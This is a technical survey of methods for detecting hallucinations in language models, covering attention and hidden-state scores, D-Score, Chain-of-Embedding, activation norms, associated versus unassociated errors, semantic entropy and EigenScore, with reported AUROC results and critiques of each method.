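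The spread-out answer looks more suspicious on both scores. But if we double the length of the nearly parallel vectors, every eigenvalue becomes four times as large and the hidden score rises by $\log 4$ to 0.19, which is higher than the spread-out answer's. The matrix entropy stays at 0.29. A high hidden score can therefore mean either longer vectors or more widely spread ones.

### LLM-Check and the attention score

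Sriramanan and colleagues propose another score that uses attention weights instead of hidden states. Each layer has several attention heads. In each head, a token divides a total weight of 1 between itself and the tokens before it, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. If we write the weights of head $i$ as an $m \times m$ matrix $A^i$, everything above the diagonal is zero. The determinant of such a matrix is just the product of its diagonal entries. With $n$ heads, the attention score is

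$$\mathrm{AS} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log A^i_{jj}$$

This is the average log weight from each token to itself. As with the hidden score, a high value counts as a sign of hallucination.

In one example, *LLM-Check* runs two versions of an article about a dinosaur documentary through Llama-2-7B. The log weights average −5.85 over the correct title, "The Ballad of Big Al", and −5.42 over the false "The Song of Big Al". They average −6.60 over the correct "The Discovery Channel" and −5.83 over the false "The National Geographic Channel". The reference documents in the prompt may explain the difference. A token in a true detail can put much of its weight on the same words in the references, which leaves less weight on itself.

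That explanation wouldn't apply to FAVA-Annotation, where the attention score did best even though the prompts contain no references. The attention score had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.72 on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 for the hidden score and at most 0.57 for scores based on the model's output probabilities. A classifier trained on labelled hidden states reached only 0.56, though it probably had only about 200 training texts.

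The attention score did worse in other tests. On RAGTruth, a set of summaries whose sources the model can consult, the attention and hidden scores both reached 0.54 on summaries that Llama-2-7B had written itself. On 500 texts into which GPT-3 had inserted errors, the attention score reached 0.70 with Llama-2, compared with 0.77 for a score based on the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The hidden score reached 0.51, which is close to guessing. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) reports between 0.49 and 0.67 for the attention score on six question-answering datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the attention score was the weakest of seven attention-based features on Llama-3.2-3B.

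Researchers also disagree about whether strong self-attention goes with more hallucination or less. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* suggests that strong self-attention shows a model building coherently on its previous step, and that weak self-attention may indicate hallucination.

These scores take little compute. On one graphics card, Sriramanan and colleagues computed the attention score for all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B in 0.22 seconds per text, and the hidden score in 2.72 seconds. But the attention score's accuracy varies widely between layers, so a user without labels could easily choose a bad one.

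### D-Score

Raimondi and colleagues count directions instead of measuring volume. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $H$, the D-Score is the number of singular values that are at least $\sigma_1/\tau$, for some chosen tolerance $\tau > 1$. In the three-token example, the singular values are 1.67, 0.32 and 0.32 for the nearly parallel answer and 1.10, 0.95 and 0.95 for the spread-out one. With $\tau = 3$, their D-Scores are 1 and 3. Doubling all the vectors changes nothing, because only the ratios between singular values matter. (Residual rank, another measure of this kind, uses the share of the summed singular values that lies outside the largest few.)

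Raimondi and colleagues argue that a false claim can add directions to the hidden states. They split the hidden states into $H = S + C$, where $S$ encodes the text's content and $C$ encodes any conflict with information the model has stored, such as counter-evidence or doubt. They assume that the directions of $C$ are perpendicular to those of $S$, and that the largest singular value of $C$ is no larger than that of $S$. The singular values of $H$ are then those of $S$ together with those of $C$. If $q$ of the singular values of $C$ are at least $\sigma_1(S)/\tau$, the D-Score rises by at least $q$.

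The algebra is correct, but it applies equally to any new content. A paragraph that moves from volcanoes to tax law could add perpendicular directions without containing an error. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that diverse or complex texts may raise the score. Experiments are needed to show whether false claims usually add more directions than true ones.

On FAVA-Annotation, the D-Score did better than the hidden score on all three models. Raimondi and colleagues don't include the attention score in their comparison, although *LLM-Check* reports it for the same models and dataset:

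| Model | Hidden score | D-Score | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.723 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.582 | 0.639 | 0.717 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 | 0.682 |

If conflict causes the extra directions, the D-Score should work better on errors that the model can recognise. Keeping only the errors that Llama-3-8B flagged when asked did raise the D-Score's AUROC for that model, as described earlier. But the same filter raised the AUROC only from 0.639 to 0.655 for Vicuna, and left it at 0.628 for Llama-2. The overall support for the conflict explanation is therefore weak, since Llama-2, which showed no improvement, had the most texts left after filtering (256, compared with 118 for Llama-3 and 134 for Vicuna).

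### Following the answer through the layers

Each of these scores describes a single layer, which has to be chosen. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this choice by using every layer. Its method, Chain-of-Embedding, averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at each layer and treats the resulting vectors $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L$ as a path through the network. Each step of the path has a length $M_l = \lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert$ and an angle $A_l$ between $h_l$ and $h_{l+1}$.

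They found that correct answers by Qwen2-7B took longer steps and changed direction less, relative to the overall distance and angle between the path's two ends. Their CoE-R score combines the two by subtraction:

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_l}{M(h_0,h_L)} - \frac{A_l}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

A higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct. Because one abnormal value can dominate this sum, they also propose CoE-C, which treats every step as an arrow in a flat plane, with length $M_l$ and direction $A_l$, and takes the length of the average arrow:

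$$\text{CoE-C} = \left|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} M_l\, e^{iA_l}\right|$$

Longer steps raise CoE-C, while arrows pointing in different directions partly cancel and lower it. Adding the same amount to every angle turns all the arrows together and leaves the score unchanged. CoE-C is therefore sensitive to how much the angles differ from each other, which isn't quite the pattern that motivated it.

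Neither score has any trained component. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested both on answers that seven models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, wrote themselves. CoE-C had an average AUROC of 0.75 on mathematics and 0.64 to 0.65 on reasoning, general knowledge and reading comprehension, compared with 0.66 and 0.55 to 0.59 for the entropy of the output probabilities. CoE-R did about as well as CoE-C except on mathematics, where an AUROC of 0.38 on Qwen1.5-7B lowered its average. That model's correct mathematics answers tended to score lower than its wrong ones. The researchers had used labels from four of the test datasets to help establish that correct answers should score higher.

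Chain-of-Embedding did much worse in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on question answering and fact-checking. CoE-C averaged between 0.52 and 0.61, CoE-R between 0.46 and 0.54, and plain output entropy between 0.66 and 0.68. With Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, CoE-R scored 0.32. Srey and colleagues found that the relation between the two features and correctness changes from model to model. A logistic regression trained on the same features with labels separated right from wrong answers better, so the features contain some information about correctness, but a fixed formula cannot assume the direction of the relation.

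Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, argue that averaging all the tokens hides the important ones. Their score is the average of two measures, dispersion and drift, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Dispersion is the average distance of the answer's tokens from their mean at each layer, averaged over layers. Drift resembles the step length in Chain-of-Embedding, but at each layer it uses only the tokens to which the last token gives the most attention. In their tests on Qwen1.5-7B, keeping the top 40 or 50% of tokens worked best. The method needs no training, but the rescaling needs a set of answers to establish the range.

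On five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, D2HScore usually did better than both Chain-of-Embedding scores. With Llama-2-7B on reading comprehension, it reached 0.72, compared with 0.60 for CoE-R. Its highest score, 0.985, came from a version of Llama trained to write out long reasoning, but CoE-C scored 0.947 there and the model's own output probabilities scored 0.925. Ding and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens. If a reasoning model reached that limit before finishing, its answer would probably be marked wrong, so some of these detectors may have been identifying unfinished answers.

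LLM-Check and Raimondi and colleagues treat greater spread as a sign of hallucination, but Ding and colleagues find that hallucinated answers are less dispersed, which they describe as a collapse into uniform, uninformative representations. In the three-token example, the dispersion is 0.26 for the nearly parallel answer and 0.77 for the spread-out one, so D2HScore would flag the nearly parallel answer, while the hidden score, matrix entropy and D-Score would all flag the other. Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Ding and colleagues used the models' own answers, many of them to mathematics problems, while the D-Score experiments and most of the LLM-Check experiments used existing passages. It seems unsafe to assume either direction for a new task.

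Srey and colleagues measure spread across layers separately for each token. They scale the token's hidden state at every layer to length 1, giving unit vectors $\hat h^{0}, \dots, \hat h^{L}$, and compute the circular variance:

$$c = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\hat h^{l} \right\rVert$$

If the vectors all point the same way, their average has length 1 and the variance is zero. If half of them point at right angles to the other half, the average has length 0.71 and the variance is $1 - 0.71 = 0.29$. Unlike Chain-of-Embedding, this variance takes account of every pair of layers, including those far apart. Srey and colleagues add the entropy of the next-token probabilities and a log-determinant that measures the spread in length as well as direction.

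These measurements need no labels, but the detector feeds them to a small transformer trained on answers marked right or wrong. The transformer receives them token by token, along with a compressed version of the hidden states. The order of the tokens can help. For the false statement "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the log-determinant jumps at "Portugal", and averaging over the sentence would dilute that signal.

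The trained detector averaged 0.795 across the three models, compared with 0.764 for the best supervised baseline. When Srey and colleagues trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on another with Ministral-8B, the average fell to 0.587. A version using only the three measurements scored slightly higher, at 0.606, while one using only hidden states scored 0.494. This suggests that measures of spread depend less on the subject matter than raw hidden states do, but a score of 0.606 is still poor.

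### Which defects the scores detect

Yeats and colleagues built answers with one defect at a time, because a benchmark that labels answers only as hallucinated or not can't show which property of an answer a score depends on. They started from 550 questions with numerical answers: 400 multiplications of numbers between 40 and 59, 70 questions about the year of a historical event, and 80 about how often a word appears in a list. Every correct answer has the same form, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438."

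They then introduced five kinds of defect, each at three levels of severity:

- An incorrect answer has the wrong number. At the highest level it is off by 100 to 999 in multiplication, 21 to 50 years in history, and 3 in counting.
- An underconfident answer contains "probably", "maybe" or, at the highest level, "not". The last of these denies the correct answer, which is hardly a lack of confidence.
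- An irrelevant answer responds to a different question from the one in the prompt, taken from another subject at the highest level.
- An incoherent answer repeats the sentence up to four times with conflicting numbers, ending with the right one.
- An incomplete answer stops early, after 70% of the text at the highest level.

Yeats and colleagues ran all of these through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and computed the hidden score, matrix entropy and attention score at each layer. The table gives the AUROC for the most severe defects, always at the layer where the score did best.

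| Defect | Questions | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Maths | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Incorrect | History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Incorrect | Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Incorrect | All three mixed | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Underconfident | All three mixed | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevant | All three mixed | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherent | All three mixed | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
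| Incomplete | All three mixed | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The hidden score works well for large multiplication errors and barely at all for counting. Mixing the subjects reduces its performance to 0.57, because correct answers in different subjects differ from each other more than right and wrong answers do within one subject. A single threshold therefore mostly separates subjects rather than right answers from wrong ones. The best layers also vary by subject. The scores worked best at layers 30 and 31, near the model's output, for multiplication, and mostly at layers 14 to 16 for history and counting.

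All three scores detect irrelevant answers much better than incorrect ones in the mixed set. The hidden score and attention score almost always rank incoherent answers as less suspicious than correct ones. Reversing the sign of these two scores would fix that but would make them fail on incorrect answers. Matrix entropy detects every incoherent answer but tends to rank incomplete answers as less suspicious than correct ones.

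Length could explain much of this pattern. Yeats and colleagues made incoherent answers by repeating text, which made them much longer than normal, and incomplete answers by cutting text, which made them shorter. If the nearly parallel answer in the three-token example had six tokens, with the same angle between every pair, its hidden score would fall from −1.19 to −1.63 and its matrix entropy would rise from 0.29 to 0.42. The attention score also tends to fall with length, because later tokens divide their attention among more tokens. If every token divided its attention evenly, the score would be −2.49 for a text of 30 tokens and −3.14 for one of 60. LLM-Check divides both its hidden score and its attention score by the number of tokens, but this doesn't remove the effect of length.

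Two features of the design probably make the scores higher than they would be in use. Yeats and colleagues used the labels to pick the best of 32 layers for each result, and they fed the model ready-made answers (teacher forcing) instead of having it generate its own. They argue that this is a reasonable substitute because the model has no awareness that it didn't write the answers. But a randomly altered product is often a number the model would be very unlikely to write, so it may produce a stronger signal than the model's own mistakes.

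### Comparing an answer with altered copies of itself

To deal with the differences between subjects, Yeats and colleagues compare each answer with copies of itself. They find the number in the answer and make six copies in which it is higher or lower by 1, 2 or 5. If $f$ is the score of the original answer, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the copies' scores, the normalised score is

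$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{s}$$

The copies share the original's subject, wording and, usually, its length, so the effects of these factors mostly cancel. A correct answer should score lower than its altered copies, but a wrong answer shouldn't stand out this way because it is just one wrong number among others.

This perturbation normalisation worked very well on the mixed set, even for the smallest errors. It raised the hidden score and matrix entropy from about 0.55 to 0.96, and the attention score from 0.55 to 0.89.

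The method also requires the model to process seven versions of the answer instead of one. Something has to locate the part of the answer to check, and for text outside their templates, Yeats and colleagues suggest using another language model. The user then has to know how to alter that part sensibly. Adding 2 to a year produces a plausible wrong year, but there is no obvious equivalent for a legal argument or the plot of a novel.

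When the original number is wrong, one of the copies may contain the correct answer. This always happens with the smallest counting errors, which are off by exactly 1. The method then resembles a multiple-choice test in which the model's response to seven numbers shows which one fits best. A simpler test would compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the seven numbers. Yeats and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it isn't clear how much the geometry adds to what the probabilities already show.

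## Activation norms and what the model has stored

LLM-Check's hidden score rises both when an answer's hidden states are long and when they point in different directions. Length can also be measured alone. The length, or L2 norm, of a hidden state $h$ with $d$ numbers is

$$\lVert h\rVert_2=\sqrt{h_1^2+h_2^2+\dots+h_d^2}$$

A vector's norm is its length, so the vector (3, 4) has a norm of 5. Computing a norm doesn't require labels, other answers or long text. But norms seem to depend mostly on how familiar the input is, and a model can make mistakes about familiar things.

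### Why familiar inputs tend to have larger norms

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. Training tends to make it stretch the directions that the training data occupy. Suppose a layer doubles a vector's component along one direction and multiplies its component along a perpendicular direction by 0.1. A familiar input of length 1, with components 0.95 and 0.31, comes out with length 1.90. An unfamiliar input with the two components swapped comes out with length 0.63. Further layers can widen the gap.

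Kang, Setlur and colleagues found this pattern in image classifiers (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023). They rotated handwritten digits and added noise to photographs. The less an image resembled the training data, the smaller its activation norms were in the later layers, and the less its hidden states overlapped with the directions that the weights amplify. The network's constant terms then largely determined the output, which drifted towards the best guess the network could make without seeing the image.

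One of the exceptions was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs lowered the norms, but adding speckled noise raised both the norms and the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore have a large norm if it resembles something the network has learned to detect.

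The norm measurements come only from image networks. Each block in a language model adds its output to the hidden state, so an unfamiliar input should make the norm grow more slowly rather than collapse.

### Norm Voting

In *NoVo*, Ho, Liang and colleagues (2025) use norms to answer multiple-choice questions. Each attention head produces its own short vector before the layer combines them (Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, with 128 numbers in each vector). The method, Norm Voting, adds each candidate answer to the question, runs the resulting texts through the model, and records the norm of every head's vector at the last token.

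Suppose one head's norms for three candidate answers are 1.2, 1.5 and 0.9. The head could vote for the second answer, which has the largest norm, or the third, which has the smallest. The method decides which rule to use, and which heads to trust, as follows:

1. It runs 30 questions with known answers through the model and records both possible votes for every head.
2. It calculates each head's accuracy under both rules and keeps the better rule for that head.
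3. It keeps the heads whose accuracy reaches the 85th percentile.
4. On a new question, each of these heads votes by its own rule, and the answer with the most votes wins.

The selection therefore uses 30 labelled questions. For the TruthfulQA test, these came from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Ho and colleagues also used 200 labelled questions from each of several datasets to set the number of questions at 30 and the percentile at 85. Norm Voting requires no training, but it is label-free only in a very loose sense, because labels determine which heads are used and whether a large norm is treated as good or bad.

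With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the method answered 78.1% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, compared with 53.9% for choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. With Llama-2-7B, the figures were 69.2% and 28.5%. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, the method lowered Mistral's accuracy from 75.3% to 63.4%.

These results don't show that true statements have larger norms. Mistral scored 72.6% on TruthfulQA when Ho and colleagues let heads vote only for the largest norm, and 76.7% when heads could vote only for the smallest. Voting for the smallest norm also did slightly better in two of the other three models. The heads may be partly responding to punctuation, since removing the full stop at the end of each answer lowered the score by 25 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 35 on a set of science questions, though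 it made no difference on three other datasets.

Norm Voting can't judge a single answer, because it only compares candidates. It scored just under 30% on TruthfulQA questions about people who share a name with someone more famous, one of its weakest categories. Ho and colleagues say the model recognises the lesser-known person but is almost always misled by the famous namesake.

### Two ways to be wrong about a person

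Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that errors caused by a misleading association are fundamentally different from guesses. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often appear together in its training text. Obama was born in Honolulu, but the model has still drawn on something it stored about Obama. If the model says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it probably has no stored information about Johnston to draw on. Cheang and colleagues call the Obama error an associated hallucination and the Johnston error an unassociated one. (They also give "Obama studied in Chicago" as a correct use of the association, which is itself a mistake. Obama taught there.)

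The Obama and Johnston examples are only illustrations. In the experiment, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B each generated free-form completions for 12,293 prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". A program compared the name or date in each answer with the correct one, and another language model judged the answers that didn't match.

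To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues relied on earlier research into how models recall facts. The early layers gather information about the subject at the subject's own tokens. Attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last token of the prompt, and the later layers turn it into an answer. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the subject and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after blocking, and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

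$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing. Suppose blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.1, and we treat all the other tokens as one. The divergence is 0.28. If the probability of "Portland" falls only from 0.10 to 0.08, the divergence is 0.0006. An error counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

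The table shows the results for LLaMA-3-8B. Mistral's were similar.

| | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Subject norm in layers 10–15, relative to correct answers | 1 | about 1 | about 0.95 |
| Cosine similarity within the group at layer 25 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| Share of answers about the least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
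| Share of answers about the most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The subject norm is the average norm of the hidden states at the subject's tokens. Unassociated errors had smaller subject norms than correct answers in nearly every layer, while associated errors closely matched correct answers. Cheang and colleagues also tested Kang and colleagues' explanation for the smaller norms. In both models, at the layer with the largest gap in norms, the subject vectors of unassociated errors overlapped less with the main directions of the feed-forward weights. However, a 5% difference between averages is small, and Cheang and colleagues don't report how well the norm alone would classify individual answers.

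The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the early layers, the hidden states at the prompts' last tokens had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in every group, since the prompts use the same few templates. They became less similar in later layers as information about each subject reached the last token. Less of this information reached it in the unassociated errors, so their hidden states stayed more alike and formed a cluster. A detector that treats unusual hidden states as suspicious could therefore rate these errors as less suspicious than correct answers.

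Popularity here means monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often a person appears in the training data. Associated errors made up 29% of all errors about the most popular subjects, but only about 1% of errors about the least popular. So a user who mostly asks about famous people will see a higher proportion of associated errors. Even for famous people, unassociated errors were more than twice as common.

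### How well detectors caught each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well existing signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested it on 200 of each. The table gives AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Trained on labels? | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
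| Hidden state at the subject | Yes | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | Yes | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | Yes | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | No | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | No | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | No | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The three probes did much worse on associated errors, and missing labels can't explain this, because the probes had plenty of labelled associated errors to learn from. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, the same kind of probe caught 87% and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. Mistral showed the same gap. The last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones, and answer probability had 0.89 and 0.46.

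The signals seem to track whether the model recalled something about the subject. Recall usually produced a correct answer in this experiment, so the signals can appear to detect truth. Their AUROC also depends on the benchmark's mix of errors. A fixed score's AUROC over mixed errors is the average of its AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common that kind is. Answer probability would have an AUROC of about 0.80 with LLaMA's mix, in which 84% of errors were unassociated, but about 0.55 if 84% were associated.

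Even a detector that removed every unassociated error and no correct answers would leave many mistakes behind. LLaMA's error rate would fall from 71% to 29%, a big improvement, but the remaining errors would be the ones that look most like real knowledge. (A lie about a well-known fact presumably involves recall too, so these signals might miss it for the same reason.)

Training the model to refuse questions had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors while still answering those it had got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of questions it had originally answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of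 new ones.

### How much of the result comes from the sorting rule

The sorting rule guarantees part of this pattern. Associated errors are by definition the ones that depend heavily on attention to the subject, so a lot of information should flow from the subject to the last token. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that corrupting the hidden states at the subject or at the last token provides independent support, because it also changed associated errors and correct answers much more than unassociated errors. But these hidden states are at the two ends of the path that the sorting rule blocks, so corrupting them should have an effect whenever blocking the path does. The rule also explains much of the cosine similarity result. If little information about the subject reaches the last token, prompts with the same template will have similar hidden states there.

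The threshold is the average divergence for correct answers, which adds a bias. Many correct answers probably fall below this average and would have counted as unassociated if they had been wrong, so some "unassociated" errors may depend on the subject as much as a typical correct answer does.

The norms and popularity figures are better evidence because the sorting rule doesn't use either directly. The probes' poor performance on associated errors doesn't follow from the rule either. A model could rely heavily on the subject and still encode whether its answer is true, and a probe with 2,000 labelled examples had a fair chance of detecting such a signal if it was simple.

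A more thorough search might find one. The last-token probe used only the final layer, whereas Lee and colleagues' probes, on models of similar size, worked best near the middle layers. The experiment also covered only short answers about people, and it didn't test EigenScore, LID or the other label-free geometric scores. These scores probably wouldn't do much better than a supervised probe on associated errors, but that is an inference.

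### Evidence from other experiments

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, reached a similar conclusion without using attention to sort errors. They invented 20,000 people, trained small language models on the biographies of 10,000 of them, and kept the rest for testing. They set attributes such as birthplace from a person's surname with probability $\rho$, and at random otherwise. A model that learns this pattern can guess confidently about a person it has no information on. As $\rho$ rose towards 0.9, every kind of detector they tried got much worse, including output entropy, an attention score and a supervised linear probe.

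They then tested GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured association by how often the names in the question and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Detection got steadily worse as association increased, and most detectors were barely better than guessing in the fifth with the strongest association. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 also became more confident and more consistent as association increased, but Wang and colleagues couldn't test the internal detectors on them because they had no access to the two models' activations.

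A label-free score also provides direct evidence. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models about famous, obscure and invented people and places. The score measures how widely activity spreads across the neurons in a feed-forward block just before the model answers. It separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and separated famous people from obscure real ones about as well. Brzezinka used labels to choose the best layer, but the AUROC was still at least 0.93 when the layer was chosen on separate data.

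Recognising a name was much easier than answering correctly. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, gave consistently correct answers for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, for none. The score was no better than the entropy of the first answer token at separating right from wrong answers about these athletes. Agreement among five sampled answers did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Some errors may have been artefacts of the grading, since the judge did not account for answers cut off by the 64-token limit.

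*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) suggests a mechanism that could connect recognition to attention. The study used sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into a small number of learned directions, to examine Google's Gemma 2 models. One direction was active for names the model recognised and another for names it did not, such as the misspelt "Michael Joordan". Adding the "unknown" direction to the hidden state of a familiar name reduced later attention to that name. The chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model already refused some of 100 test questions about unfamiliar names, and adding this direction made it refuse almost all of them. Adding the "known" direction increased attention and could make the model invent facts about a person who didn't exist.

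Recognition therefore seems to affect the model's behavior, rather than merely accompany correct answers. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a direction that separates right from wrong answers when the model does respond. The best one, in an earlier Gemma model, had an AUROC of only 0.73.

The role of popularity is less certain. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared a supervised familiarity score with Polish Wikipedia page views for 1,200 Polish people and cities. The average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 in models adapted to Polish, but at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 in a version of Llama-3.1-8B. Page views are probably a reasonable measure of familiarity only when the training data cover the same people and cities in similar proportions.

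*The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested whether a subject's popularity explains errors that a model repeats consistently, which are hard to detect. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, popularity predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.41, so popular subjects didn't account for them. Misleading associations could still be the cause, because in Wang and colleagues' experiment a surname was enough to create one, no matter how obscure the person was.

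Many errors also occur when the model has the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists, then checked separately whether they could answer the two questions that decided the choice. In 61% of its errors, one Claude configuration answered both questions correctly. Across the models, complete ignorance of the relevant facts accounted for at most 5.5% of errors.

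An older result seems to point the other way. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) gave LLaMA-2 models a question followed by either a correct or a false answer, and compared the final hidden state before and after the answer. On average, correct answers changed the state's direction more than false ones did, and the difference was slightly larger for questions designed to provoke mistakes. But the answers were ready-made, so the difference may partly reflect their wording. Cheang and colleagues instead studied false answers that the models had produced themselves.

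Changing the question may reveal errors that a single set of hidden states doesn't. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) examines cases where a model has the right information but a competing association between a name and a keyword leads it to the wrong answer. Altering the keywords worked particularly well for detecting these errors. No family of detectors was best on every benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as one would expect if the benchmarks contain different mixtures of errors.

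## Spread across several sampled answers

When a language model lacks the information to answer a question, it will often give a different answer each time. Sampling-based detectors ask the model the same question several times and measure how far apart the answers are. The answers can differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. The simplest sampling-based detector counts how many answers agree, like the five-answer check in Cheang and colleagues' comparison.

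### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) look for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might name the correct protein variant in some samples and a different one in others.

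Differences in wording would make a confident model look uncertain, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group the answers by meaning:

1. They sample ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. They take each answer in turn and ask a separate language model whether it and the first answer in an existing group entail each other, meaning that each implies the other in the context of the question. If they do, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
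3. They calculate the entropy over the groups, where $p_c$ is the share of group $c$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The full method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. A simpler version just counts answers, and it works about as well. With ten answers, the simpler version gives:

| Answers in each group | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 0 | 0 |
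| 7, 3 | 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 | 0.61 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.3 × 1.204 | 1.09 |

The score describes the question rather than any particular answer, so in the second row it would be 0.61 whether the seven answers or the three were right. It is also an estimate. If a model gives a rival answer 10% of the time, ten samples will all agree in 35% of cases, and the estimated entropy will be zero.

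Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of task and model, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a supervised classifier on the model's final hidden state. The classifier had only 400 labelled training examples per dataset, so its lower score isn't strong evidence against using labels. Farquhar and colleagues also withheld the background passages supplied with some questions, because the models made too few errors with them. This probably increased the share of errors that were guesses, which semantic entropy detects best.

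The grouping step can go wrong. Asked when a television company launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups, so it flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

Longer texts need an extra step, because a resampled paragraph may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography written by GPT-4 into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question. The method did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but the test had only 150 claims about 21 people.

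### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure the spread inside the model, so they don't need another model to compare meanings. They sample $K$ answers and take the hidden state of each answer's last token in the middle layer. From these vectors they form a $K \times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It resembles the Gram matrix used for LLM-Check's hidden score, but with one row per answer instead of one per token. They add a small constant $\alpha = 0.001$ to its diagonal and average the logarithms of the eigenvalues:

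$$\mathrm{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

A high score counts as a sign of hallucination. Without the constant, any repeated answer would produce an eigenvalue of zero, which has no logarithm.

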